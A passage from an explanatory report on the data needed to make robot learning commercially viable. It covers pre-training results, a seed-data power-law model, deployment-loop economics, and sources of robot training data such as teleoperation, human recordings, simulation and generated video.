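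A lower prediction error may not mean a more successful robot. Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that prediction error often failed to track success, but *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that it closely tracked the robot's performance as pre-training grew. *Physical AI* concludes that nobody has yet established a dependable link between the two. Generalist also ran blind comparisons on physical robots, and more pre-training raised the success rate when each model had 5.6 hours of task data. But the highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, took more than 550 hours of task data.

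GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist's results for each task show how unevenly the earlier models did:

| Task | GEN-0 design without pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns are the clearest evidence that pre-training helps, because both use the same model design. GEN-1 also learned from its own attempts, but Generalist did not say how many in its announcement, so it is unclear how much practice the 99% required or whether the hour includes it.

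GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, needed far less data on simpler tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. In the most extreme test, the researchers gave the model one 3-to-12-second recording of the task and no further training. The model keeps the last 30 seconds of video and sensor readings in memory, so they put the recording there, much as a person might paste an example into a chatbot. The robot then succeeded 59% of the time on average.

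One training step on one minute of data raised performance to 66.5%, and ten steps on five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) raised it to 83%. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task.

These numbers do not form a single learning curve, because GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 faced different tasks. They also probably measure something narrower than learning from scratch, since the ten steps changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, which Generalist interprets as slightly rearranging what the model already knew. Paxton (2026) explains in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that "put away the groceries" does not tell a robot where the milk goes or which way the labels should face, but a single demonstration shows it both. If the model already has the necessary skills, one example may be enough to pick out the right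 ones. A task that calls for a skill it lacks would presumably need much more data.

The model can go somewhat beyond its examples. After training on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it picked up the block with a dustpan when given one. Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million scenes of its pre-training data and found nothing much like that.

An 83% success rate is still too low for even the easiest parcel job in the earlier example, which needed 92.9%. Long jobs are also a problem because the demonstration and the robot's view of its own progress have to share 30 seconds of memory. In at least one case, joining two short recordings let the robot unzip a pouch and then take out the money, but that task is far shorter than an hour of assembly. Generalist ran all the published tests itself, and none gives a success rate from a customer's site. Still, a robot that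 is mostly competent after five minutes can begin practising or working under supervision much sooner.

### Whether pre-training only moves the bottleneck

An obvious objection is that pre-training only moves the data shortage to an earlier stage. Generalist's recordings total 57 years, which would take one person 250 years of full-time work to record. Robots said to learn a task from a single demonstration may also have learned from a lot of other data. Zheng and colleagues' robot folded shirts with 88% success after one robot demonstration, but it had also learned from 100 human demonstrations of the same task, 54 hours of human and robot recordings of other tabletop tasks, and 20,854 hours of first-person video. When the researchers left out either the video or the tabletop recordings, the robot failed.

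The objection is right about the total, but a developer pays for pre-training once and can use it for many jobs. Suppose a policy trained for a single job needs 500 hours of demonstrations, and a pre-trained model needs one hour per job after 500,000 hours of pre-training. After about 1,000 jobs, the pre-trained model has used less data overall. If the pre-training data are recordings of people, and an hour of recording costs a tenth as much as an hour of operating a robot, the pre-trained model becomes cheaper after about 100 jobs. A company with three customers would do better to train for each job separately or start from somebody else's model.

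Other people's data are becoming easier to get. Ma and colleagues have released their trained models and 50,000 hours of video with labels for hand movements, about four-fifths of it from the internet. At the pace Generalist had reached by late 2025, collecting half a million hours of data would take less than a year. Money can therefore fix the upstream shortage, but money alone cannot produce experience from customers who have not yet bought a robot.

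However, pre-training also has diminishing returns. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) pre-trained versions of a model on up to 20,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, gave every version the same further training on robot data, and tested each on four household tasks in places it had never seen. The success rate was 26% without this pre-training, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000. The failure rate therefore fell from 47% to 25% as the data grew eightfold, a slope of about 0.3. If that slope held, reaching 99% success through pre-training alone would take around 800 million hours.

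Other groups find the same pattern of steady but slowing gains. Zheng and colleagues' robot averaged 0.30 on a task-completion scale after training on 1,000 hours of human video and 0.71 after 20,000. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports that success on physical robots rose by roughly equal amounts each time the data doubled between 200 and 3,000 hours. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that performance on three types of robot kept improving from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

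The gains are largest when conditions change. On four physical tasks with a different tablecloth and lighting, Ma and colleagues' model succeeded 2.5% of the time without human video and 67.5% with 50,000 hours of it. Pre-training seems to help a robot cope with new places, but it seems to take a very large amount of data to remove the last few failures this way. Xiaomi's model learned four new tasks to 75% success from an average of nine hours of data each, so even a strong pre-trained model may need far more than one hour per task, depending on the task and the learning method.

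Some developers hope to skip task data altogether. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces a model that, according to the company, can control new two-armed robots without any demonstrations from them. Dream Labs calls this a first step toward breaking the chicken-and-egg problem, since a capable pair of arms can now cost as little as $2,000 and would be useful as soon as somebody plugged it in. Its usefulness would depend on its success rate. When Ma and colleagues tried a similar approach on 20 physical tasks, their model succeeded 20% of the time after training on 14,600 hours of robot recordings, and 30.5% after they added 45,900 hours of human video.

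### Could AI research produce a better learner?

All of these estimates assume learning methods like today's. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could invent much better methods. Once AI systems can do AI research as well as people, a company could run them in its data centres and make many years of progress in about one. The resulting learners could match or exceed people's sample efficiency, and people show that at least the human level is possible. The essay suggests several routes, including better training from scratch, learning from examples in memory as GEN-1.5 does, and practice data that AI generates for itself.

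Forethought argues that a learning method invented on digital tasks could also work in the physical world, because methods generalise more widely than the models they train. A network that has learned chess cannot play Go, but one learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Engineers designed the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to process text, and it now also works for images, sound and robot control.

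The new learner would still need examples of real work. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, giving AI about 300 years of experience. It expects AI to be able to do most work in competitive industries within about a year of the research boom. It is least sure whether companies would share the data that give them a competitive advantage, though it thinks exclusive deals could persuade many of them.

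Three hundred working years come to about 600,000 hours per job, more than Generalist used to pre-train GEN-1 for all its tasks. A robot that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less, since apprentices learn a trade in much less than 300 years. But that efficiency is a less secure assumption for physical skills than for desk work, where a screen recording captures nearly everything the worker does.

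Apprentices need little task data partly because of their pre-training. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours, and spent much of that time moving and handling things with the same body that will do the job. A robot with different hands needs some other way to learn what its body can do. Recordings of people help, but Zheng and colleagues still needed a few hours of matching robot recordings before one demonstration was enough.

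Head cameras also don't directly measure hand movements or grip force. When Ma and colleagues pre-trained a model only to predict what would come next in 1,000 hours of video, it succeeded 13% of the time on unfamiliar backgrounds, compared with 34.8% when it also learned hand movements for about half of the video. Longer training on the video alone did not help. Both research groups relied on software that estimates hand positions from ordinary video, and Forethought's recordings could be labelled the same way. But video does not show how hard somebody is squeezing a connector. A robot could learn that by trying, which would require more attempts on physical machines.

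Better learning methods cannot recover information that a robot's sensors never collect. Without the wrist camera, the robot in the peg experiments could not achieve as tight a fit, however many demonstrations it had. A superhuman learner might get more out of the remaining camera, but some jobs will need a better hand or a new sensor, which somebody has to design and build.

Finally, a robot that learns from less data still needs just as much testing to show that it is reliable. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, showing that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 successes in a row. If each attempt takes a minute, that is 50 hours of testing. If each attempt is a half-hour hotel room cleaning, it is 1,500 hours, or about two months for one robot working day and night.

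## Calculating whether the loop can start

A developer who knows roughly how reliable a robot must be, and how its failure rate falls as it gets more data, can estimate how much data the robot needs before anyone will pay for it. The model in this section uses made-up numbers and is too simple to forecast a particular product, but it shows which quantities matter most and why a modest investment in data can achieve nothing.

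### The seed data formula

The model is the power law from the previous section with sample efficiency $s$ added. Let $e$ be the robot's error, or failure rate, and $D$ the hours of data it has learned from. Then

$$e = a\,(sD)^{-b}$$

Here $s$ is the robot's learning efficiency relative to a reference learner, so a robot with $s = 10$ learns as much from one hour as the reference learner does from ten. The constant $a$ is the reference learner's error after one hour, and $b$ is again the slope.

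Customers appear only when $e$ falls to the break-even error $e^*$, which is one minus the break-even reliability. Setting $e = e^*$ and solving for $D$ gives the seed data that the developer needs before the first customer:

$$D^* = \frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a}{e^*}\right)^{1/b}$$

Suppose the robot fails half the time after one hour of data ($a = 0.5$), $s = 1$, and customers will accept a 2% error rate, so the error has to fall 25-fold. If the slope is 0.5, that takes $25^2 = 625$ hours of data, which one person could record in about four months of full-time work. If the slope is 0.25, it takes $25^4$, or about 390,000 hours, and the same person would need nearly 200 years.

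A tenfold gain in sample efficiency cuts both figures tenfold, to about 63 hours and 39,000 hours. Generalist says it achieved a gain of that size in some tests, where GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data. Raising the slope from 0.25 to 0.30 would cut the larger figure almost as much, by a factor of 8.5, and raising it to 0.5 would cut it by a factor of 625. Better sample efficiency reduces the data needed by the same proportion whatever the target, while a steeper slope reduces it by a larger proportion when the target is stricter.

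Developers can make the slope steeper by using more varied data or a larger model. *WorldToken* (2026) describes five sizes of model trained on datasets that grew 58-fold. The error in predicting movements fell with a slope of 0.15 for one model, which would need about 99 times as much data to halve its error. Higher-capacity models had a slope of about 0.21 and would need about 27 times as much. However, the larger models did not always get comparably better at the tasks. A model can also be too small to have a useful slope. When Xu and colleagues taught a simulated robot to roll a ball at a target, more data brought no predictable improvement until they enlarged the network.

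The choice of job affects the seed data through $e^*$. These are the amounts for the parcel sorter from the earlier example, again with $a = 0.5$ and $s = 1$:

| Cost of one failure | Break-even error | Seed data if the slope is 0.5 | Seed data if the slope is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 7.1% | 49 hours | 2,400 hours |
| $5 | 1.6% | 1,000 hours | 1 million hours |
| $20 | 0.4% | 16,000 hours | 250 million hours |

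Moving from a job where a failure costs $5 to one where it costs $1 cuts the seed data needed by a factor of about 21 at the steeper slope and more than 400 at the shallower one. Both gains are larger than the gain from a learner that is ten times as efficient.

### Two resting points

Below $D^*$, the robot has no customers, so it collects no deployment data and does not improve on its own. If the threshold is 625 hours, a developer who has 300 hours of data and pays for another 200 still has no customers. Above $D^*$, the deployment loop sustains its own growth.

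Economists have described the same pattern in communication networks, where a fax machine is useless to its only owner. Economides and Himmelberg showed in *Critical Mass and Network Size with Application to the US Fax Market* that over a range of prices a network can have three possible sizes: zero, a large stable size, and an unstable size in between. They call the smallest network that can sustain itself the critical mass. A fax network could in principle pass its threshold if enough people expected it to be large and bought machines at the same time. If a thousand customers bought an unreliable robot on the same day, it would still be unreliable, although they would produce data quickly if they kept using it.

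Farboodi and Veldkamp's *A Model of the Data Economy* (2026) comes closer to the robot case. In their model, firms use data from past sales to make better products, which sell more and so generate more data. A firm with little data earns little, so it produces little and remains short of data, which they call a poverty trap. A firm that escapes grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as extra data become less useful. Under some conditions, diminishing returns outweigh the feedback from the start, and a small firm grows at a declining rate instead of being trapped. They also show that if a new firm has no data and its first product is bad enough, it can never make a profit without first making a loss. A robot company can take that loss by paying for seed data or by selling below cost.

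The threshold is less sharp than $D^*$ suggests, because customers differ. With a slope of 0.5, a developer with 49 hours of data could start with the customer whose failures cost $1 and improve the robot there until it can serve the customer whose failures cost $5. If every working hour were as useful as an hour of seed data, this would take one robot two months at 6,000 working hours a year. If the robot learned only from its failures, it would take about seven years.

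### Learning slows as failures become rare

The second estimate is so much longer because a good robot seldom fails. Let $T$ be the total hours that the fleet has worked. If only the failures are useful, new data arrive in proportion to the error:

$$\frac{dD}{dT} = e = a\,(sD)^{-b}$$

Solving this, and ignoring the seed data once the robot has collected much more than it started with, gives

$$D \propto T^{\,1/(1+b)}, \qquad e \propto T^{-b/(1+b)}$$

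With $b = 0.5$, the error falls as the cube root of robot time. Halving it takes eight times as much robot time instead of four, because the robot needs four times as much data and each new failure takes twice as long to turn up once the error has halved. With $b = 0.25$, halving the error takes 32 times as much robot time instead of 16.

Suppose ten robots start with 625 hours of seed data and an error of 2%, and together work 60,000 hours a year. If the slope is 0.5 and they learn only from failures, they need about 2.4 years to reach 1% and another 19 years to reach 0.5%. If they learned from every hour, these steps would take under two weeks and about six weeks. A correction from a person might be worth more than an ordinary hour of data. That would shorten both failure-only times in the same proportion, so the second step would still take eight times as long as the first.

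Real robots probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and the evidence suggests that routine successes are worth much less than failures. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a square nut over a peg. Adding the robot's own successful movements to the human examples lowered its success rate by 3.4 percentage points. The successes were still useful for training a separate network, which learned from everything the robot had done to choose among the movements the policy proposed. This helped in later rounds of training.

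*EndoRSI* (2026) describes a similar comparison on an endoscopic robot. One series of policies learned repeatedly from its own successes and stalled at 3 successful insertions out of 21. Another series, which also learned from failures starting with its second update, improved from 2 out of 21 to 17. The failures may not explain the whole gap, because the two series also differed in their starting data, instructions and settings, and the better one had improved from 2 to 8 before it used any failures.

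Paxton argues in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* that useful failures get harder to find as a policy improves, and that current robots need a lot of data on each unusual case to learn to handle it. In his example, a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts took about four months to improve its success rate from 90.2% to 98%. Paxton considers that result impressive, but it still leaves the robot on the edge of being usable in production.

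Engineers have long seen conventional machines improve along a similar curve. In 1964 J. T. Duane plotted the average time between a machine's failures against its total running time on logarithmic axes, and NIST, the US standards agency, says that many engineers have since found the same roughly straight line. According to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, the failure rate during a reliability programme typically falls with a slope of 0.3 to 0.6 against running time. For a robot that learns only from failures, the equivalent slope is $b/(1+b)$, which is 0.33 when $b$ is 0.5 and 0.22 at the average of 0.276 that Sartor and Thompson found for robot learning. At that average, the robot would improve more slowly than an ordinary machine in a reliability programme, possibly because an engineer who redesigns a cracked bracket eliminates that failure, while a policy may need many examples of the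 same mistake.

A developer can partly avoid the slowdown by deliberately looking for failures. Ankile and colleagues' policy succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. It therefore failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and less than 1% of the time elsewhere. An operator who set up only the hard positions would see failures almost four times as often.

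Their method starts some of each round's attempts where the policy failed before and the rest where it has hardly been tried. Combined with the movement-choosing network, this raised the final success rate on three physical tasks by 10 to 34 points over ordinary collection with the same number of supervised attempts. But somebody has to place the objects, and the developer can't control how a customer's parcels arrive, so it would have to recreate the customer's hard cases somewhere else.

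### What a larger fleet changes

Adding robots doesn't change how much robot time each improvement takes, but the robot time accumulates faster. If the fleet doubles every year, its total working time eventually doubles every year too. With a slope of 0.5 and learning only from failures, the error then halves every three years, whereas with a fixed fleet each halving would take eight times as long as the one before.

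This condition is hard to meet. The number of failures a month is proportional to the size of the fleet times its error, so a fleet that doubles each time its error halves still produces the same number of failures a month. Halving the error at regular intervals requires the fleet to grow eightfold each time. A company could go from 10 robots to 80 and then to 640, but it would soon need a very large market to continue.

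New customers also bring new objects and rooms. The robots will probably fail more often at first, which is bad for the customers but produces more useful data per hour. The extra variety may also steepen the slope, and then the fleet would not have to grow as fast.

### When the assumptions fail

The model uses one error curve for all tasks, which is clearly wrong. Slopes differed widely in the peg experiments, and the slope was only 0.06 when Xu and colleagues had the simulated robot stack blocks on a very narrow base. Data from one job may also help little with the next, especially if developers constrain each job tightly to make the robot reliable, as Paxton expects. A developer would notice this when the robot initially performed about as badly at each new site as it had at the first. Each job would then have its own threshold and need its own seed data, and the company would need more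 engineers for each new customer.

Retraining also costs something, and it doesn't always help. In one test in *F4R* (2026), researchers retrained a robot on its own failures. Its success rate rose from 65% to 100% at putting fruit in a basket but fell from 60% to 50% at putting a cup on a coaster. A customer who only needed cups moved would have been worse off after this update. A second round raised the cup task to 90% and brought the average for the two tasks to 92.5%, up from 62.5% before retraining. A developer therefore has to test every update before releasing it.

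The benefit of each update shrinks as well. In the parcel example, a robot with a 2% error rate breaks even if each failure costs $3.88. Cutting the error rate to 1% earns an extra $12 an hour, and cutting it to 0.5% earns only another $6. If every update costs the same, the developer will eventually stop retraining because another update isn't worth its cost, and the error rate will stay level even though data keep coming in.

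Finally, old recordings may gradually lose their value as the job changes, for example when manufacturers redesign packaging or customers rearrange their shelves. Farboodi and Veldkamp note that companies write data off over three years under accounting rules, or about 30% a year, but they expect the true rate to vary widely.

If the data lose 30% of their value a year and the robot learns only from failures, the developer needs enough seed data to start and enough robots to replace the value lost. At the 2% threshold, two robots working 6,000 hours a year are enough if the slope is 0.5. If the slope is 0.25, the developer needs nearly a thousand robots because it has a much larger stock of data to maintain.

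With the fleet of ten, the error settles at about 1.1% in the first case. In the second, it starts rising soon after launch and heads towards 5%, well above what customers will accept. The developer would then lose its first customers after paying for 390,000 hours of seed data.

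## Gathering the first data before there are customers

A developer without customers has to record, simulate, buy or borrow its initial data. Goldberg's estimate that robots are 100,000 years of data behind is the usual measure of how little robot data exists, but the figure needs explanation.

### The 100,000-year gap

The estimate converts training data into the time a person would need to take it in. Goldberg gives only the result, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct for text. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. Potter puts the training data of the biggest language models at tens of trillions of tokens. For 20 trillion tokens and a reader who never stops, the time is

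$$\frac{20 \times 10^{12}}{1.3 \times 300 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 98{,}000 \text{ years}$$

The size of the data gap between robots and language models depends on which language model is used for comparison. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would take a person only about 1,500 years to read. For robots, Goldberg counted one year of data, the size of the largest set of teleoperated recordings in 2025.

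An hour of reading and an hour of robot work do not contain comparable amounts of information. A reader takes in about 6.5 tokens a second. A robot camera that takes ten pictures a second, at 200 tokens each, produces 2,000 tokens a second, about 300 times as many. But most of those tokens repeat the previous picture, showing the same table with the same cup a few millimetres further left.

In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay in the newsletter It Can Think, Paxton counts one useful token per picture. At that rate, one robot would need about 6,300 years to match the 2 trillion tokens used to train the language model Llama 2. Paxton multiplies this by ten for idle and wasted time and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. By Paxton's estimate, a fleet of 1,000 robots would cut the time to 70 years, and simulation and video of people would each cut it another tenfold, to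 0.7 years, at a cost of about a billion dollars.

The last two steps are the weak ones. Paxton based them on experiments that mixed a lot of simulated or human data with a little robot data, but a ten-to-one mixture doesn't show that the ten parts replaced an equal amount of robot data. In *Data Pyramid and Data Flywheel for Robotic Foundation Models*, Yuke Zhu, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin and NVIDIA, reports a less favourable case. A policy trained on 50 real demonstrations succeeded 13.6% of the time, and adding 45,000 simulated ones raised that to 24.4%.

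Datasets for training robots have become much larger since 2025, mostly because companies began to record people instead of robots. The fastest-growing is Index, a dataset of human activity from the humanoid robot company Figure. According to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026), more than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second.

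| Collection | What it records | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allshire and colleagues (largest open robot dataset) | Teleoperated robot arms | 3,553 | 0.4 |
| Physical Intelligence, for its first model | Robots | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Ambi Robotics | Parcel sorters at work | 200,000 | 23 |
| Generalist | People wearing devices | 500,000 | 57 |
| Figure's Index | People's everyday activity | 18 million a year | 2,100 a year |

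At its present pace, Index would reach 100,000 years of data in a little under 50 years. Open robot recordings have grown far more slowly. *MolmoB0T* (2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, lists three other open sets of real robot data, which together with the 3,553 hours total about 8,900 hours, or one year. Ambi's total, from MIT LIDS's announcement of a talk by Goldberg, is much larger but covers only parcels.

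A developer can win a first customer before closing the whole gap, with only enough data to pass the break-even rate at one job. A model that has already learned from other data may need very little from the robot itself, as GEN-1 did. The main considerations are the price of a usable hour of data from each source and how much of that data carries over to the robot.

### Steering the robot

Teleoperation gives the data closest to what the robot needs, because every recorded movement is one the robot can make. Operators either move controls linked to the arms or wear virtual reality headsets. In China, a reporter for Understanding AI watched men in headsets steer humanoids to open fridges, sweep up trash and move pillows. Whole buildings of operators, some state-funded, now do this all day.

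Teleoperation is expensive because it takes both a person and a robot. *MolmoB0T* estimates that an operator needs about three hours to produce one hour of recordings, since somebody has to reset the scene and operators make mistakes. With the $30 wage and the $12 hourly robot cost from the parcel example, a recorded hour costs $126. Potter believes that only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. If half of them are, a usable hour costs about $250. Even if all of them were useful, 100,000 years of recordings would cost $110 billion.

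Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so their recordings are a poor guide to delicate work. The recordings are also specific to one robot. Fu (2026) points out in the Berkeley doctoral thesis *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* that new robots come out every year and each will almost certainly need new recordings.

A robot can sometimes collect examples alone. Fu describes one that learned to insert a USB connector by starting with the connector already plugged in. A person guided the arm to that position once. The robot then gripped the connector in 125 ways, unplugged it each time, moved to 375 positions nearby and took a picture at each. Because it knew where the socket was, it could label every picture with the correct movement back. In two hours, it also used a touch sensor to collect 2,000 examples of how the connector sat in the gripper. The trained robot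 succeeded in 45 of 45 insertions, while two other methods succeeded in 1 and 0.

This worked because pulling out a connector gently is safe and reversible, unlike dropping an egg. Engineers also have to design the movements and safety limits for each job, which costs far more than the electricity the robot uses while it practises.

### Recording people

A cheaper method collects data without a robot. A person holds a gripper like the robot's with a camera on it, and software works out the gripper's path from the video. Gloves and exoskeletons, which are frames worn on the body, do something similar for other kinds of robot hand and make the wearer move more like a robot. A collector can carry the equipment into a different kitchen every hour, and the recordings can train more than one type of robot.

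If the wearer also needed three hours for each recorded hour, that hour would cost $90 at the same wage. But someone wearing the device during an ordinary job has no scenes to reset, so the collector might pay only a bonus on top of normal wages. The recordings are less exact than those from teleoperation, because the software estimates the gripper's position and the person may reach in ways the robot's arm can't.

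Head cameras are cheaper still and leave the hands free. Software estimates the hand's position in each picture and translates wrist or fingertip movements into movements of the robot's gripper. Fu says these estimates are much noisier than a robot's readings of its own joints. Fu pre-trained a policy on 15,600 recorded hand movements, then trained it on robot data. Success on unfamiliar pick-and-place tasks rose from 62% to 70%, while success on familiar ones hardly changed. The 8-point gain could be chance, since there were only 70 trials of the unfamiliar tasks.

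Some skills transfer from people to robots more easily than others. Figure reports in *Project Go-Big* that a robot learned to navigate cluttered rooms on conversational instructions from human video alone. A person and a humanoid take much the same path around a sofa, and small errors in that path matter little. The same errors in fingertip position would make the robot miss a towel.

Figure tested a harder kind of transfer in September 2026 with its Helix 2.5 model. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that the robot had never entered and had it tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, got no credit for a partly finished job, and failed if a person stepped in even once for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 blind trials, or 56%.

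Figure trained a second policy with the same design and task data, but without first training it on Index. That policy succeeded 9% of the time (Fox gives 8%). The difference between the two policies is far too large to be chance.

However, the 9% policy started from random settings. Many robot policies, including Figure's previous model, Helix 02, start from a model already trained on pictures and text. The experiment therefore shows that starting from Index works much better than starting from random settings, but not how much better it works than the usual starting point.

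The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on all three chores elsewhere. Helix 2.5 needed half as much data on these chores as Helix 02 to reach a similar success rate, even though Helix 02 was tested where it had trained. This fits the earlier evidence that varied data help a robot most when the surroundings change.

Figure then trained four models on different amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that the error in predicting movements fell steadily with more data, and that the largest run's error could be predicted from the smaller runs to within 0.54%. As with Generalist's curve, the forecast is of prediction error, which doesn't always track task success.

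The robot is also better at each movement than the 56% suggests. A robot that puts away each toy correctly 96% of the time clears a room of 14 toys only 56% of the time. Still, a household would see a robot that leaves nearly half its jobs unfinished. Few companies could copy the collection effort behind even that result. Index grows by about 18 million hours a year, which would cost $92 million even at $5 an hour, and Figure has committed another $3.5 billion to computing.

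### Using video from the internet

Internet video costs almost nothing to collect, but there isn't enough of it. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would fill a third of the gap, and much of it doesn't show anyone handling objects.

OKAMI, a method from Zhu's group, recovers a person's movements from a single video. A vision-language model names the objects in the video, and other software tracks them and reconstructs the person's body and hands in three dimensions. The robot finds the same kinds of object in front of it, and the software adapts the person's movements to where those objects are. A humanoid using this method closed a laptop in 83.3% of attempts, put snacks on a plate in 75%, and sprinkled salt in 58.3%. These rates are useful for a single video, but far below what a customer would accept.

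In 2025, Goldberg did not expect anybody to extract precise hand movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. Precision may matter less if developers use the video only for pre-training. Pre-training on Ma and colleagues' 50,000 hours of video, most of it from the internet, greatly improved a robot's performance in unfamiliar conditions, even though the hand positions were estimates. The robot still learned its exact movements from demonstrations on its own arms.

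### Simulating with randomised settings

A simulator can produce data without people or robots, but it doesn't match the real world exactly. The standard remedy for this sim-to-real gap is to randomise the simulation so widely that the real world looks like one more variation.

The Allen Institute's study is one of the largest open tests of this idea. Its software picks one of more than 200,000 indoor scenes, adds objects, and varies the lighting, surface textures, friction, weight and camera positions. A conventional motion planner carries out the task using the exact position of everything in the simulation. If it drops the object, it tries again, so the recordings include recoveries, which human demonstrations often lack. The software keeps only the episodes that end in success. This produced 1.7 million episodes, totalling 5,704 hours, in 94,200 settings.

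At cloud prices, an hour of this data costs $2 to $5, so generating the whole collection cost roughly $11,000 to $29,000, excluding the engineers' time. One graphics processor produces slightly less than an hour of data per hour, only about 2.6 times as fast as a teleoperator. But a developer can rent a hundred processors within a day, whereas hiring and training a hundred operators and buying their robots takes months.

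The researchers trained a policy, MolmoBot, on the simulated data alone and tested it in 120 trials on a physical arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. It picked up objects and placed them where instructed in 79.2% of trials. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2%.

The simulated data account for only part of this lead, and the rest came with a different model. A copy of π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence design, succeeded 46.5% of the time when trained on the same simulated data. That was much better than the original π0, which had learned from real recordings, so the simulated data were a good substitute on these tasks.

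It is less clear that the 94,200 settings were necessary. In separate tests on picking up objects, more demonstrations improved performance, but more settings made little difference. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that variety counts for more than repetition. However, each simulated setting already contains several rooms, and the vision model had been trained on a huge range of pictures before the robot training began. There were also only 30 physical trials per version, too few to detect a modest benefit.

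The robot did worse at opening doors. It grasped the handle in 4 of 9 real trials and opened the door in 2, with some hardware faults. In simulation, a similar policy opened 77.7% of doors. The researchers left out tight insertions and soft materials such as cloth, rope and food, because today's simulators don't reproduce them well enough. The limit is what simulators can represent, not cost, since 100,000 years of simulation would cost only about $2 billion to $4 billion at $2 to $5 an hour.

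Another method avoids simulating contact. In Real2Render2Real, a system Fu describes, a person scans the objects and records one video of the task. Software moves the scanned objects as the person moved them, draws a robot whose gripper follows their motion, and varies the starting positions and lighting. After ten minutes of preparation, one graphics processor produces episodes 27 times as fast as a teleoperator. Fu reports that policies trained on enough of these episodes matched policies trained on teleoperation. The episodes can teach a robot where to move but not how hard to press, because the rendered scenes don't include contact forces.

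### Why simulation taught walking first

Simulation works much better for legs than for hands. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written control code with a network that learned from simulation and 1,000 hours of human movement. Understanding AI describes a Skild model that practised for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation and could then control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed its legs in half.

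The physics of walking is relatively simple. The robot's designers know the weight and shape of its limbs, and the main contact is between a few feet and the ground. If a simulated floor is a little too slippery, the robot can correct itself at the next step. Walking also gives a steady learning signal, because a robot that stays up for three seconds has done better than one that stays up for two. The controller can rely mostly on joint and balance sensors, so it matters little whether the simulated floor looks real.

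Handling objects has none of these advantages. Objects differ in shape, weight, stiffness and friction, and the contact changes as fingers slide and surfaces bend. A robot that loses its grip on a glass usually can't try again. Learning by trial and error is also harder when nearly all early attempts fail in the same way and provide little information, as in the hammering experiment.

Some researchers think more simulation will close the gap between simulation and reality too. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Allen Institute's work, told the newsletter Understanding AI that the team had bet on overcoming the gap with "large amounts of diversity in simulation". Skild's Deepak Pathak argues that a model trained to adapt to enough simulated surroundings and robot bodies will adapt to reality in the same way. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic.

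Krishna's results support this view for rigid objects on a table, but not yet for laundry, because randomisation helps only if real conditions fall within the range the simulator can produce. Varying friction can make up for a slightly wrong value. But if the simulator has no good model of how a shirt folds over itself, there may be no setting that comes close.

### Generating episodes with video models

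Video models may get around that problem because they learn from footage how cloth looks when it moves. A developer gives the model a picture of a robot at a table and a description of a task, and the model generates a video of the robot doing it. A second model, called an inverse dynamics model, estimates the joint movements that would have led from each frame to the next. The result is an episode with pictures and movements, like a teleoperated one.

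Once the model exists, extra episodes need only computing time. But training the second model requires recordings from a robot, because it has to learn how joint movements change the picture. The alternative Fu lists is to train the video model further on a large amount of robot data, so both routes need data from a robot.

Mistakes in generated video are also harder to catch than mistakes in simulation. A simulator with the wrong friction still applies the same physics throughout, whereas a video model can show a gripper passing through the edge of a cup, and the inverse dynamics model will label that movement like any other. Generated video is probably safest for adding new backgrounds, lighting and objects to a task the robot already knows.

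### Borrowing from language models

Much of what a robot needs to know has nothing to do with movement. To put a banana in the black bowl, it must recognise a banana, a bowl and the colour black, which models trained on pictures and text can already do. Fu tested how much such a model helps a robot policy called OTTER. With a pretrained model that matches pictures to words, the policy succeeded in 62% of trials on unfamiliar pick-and-place tasks, compared with 11% with a vision network trained only on robot recordings. When robot training was allowed to alter the pretrained model, success was only 15%, so training on a small robot dataset can damage what the model learned from pictures and text.

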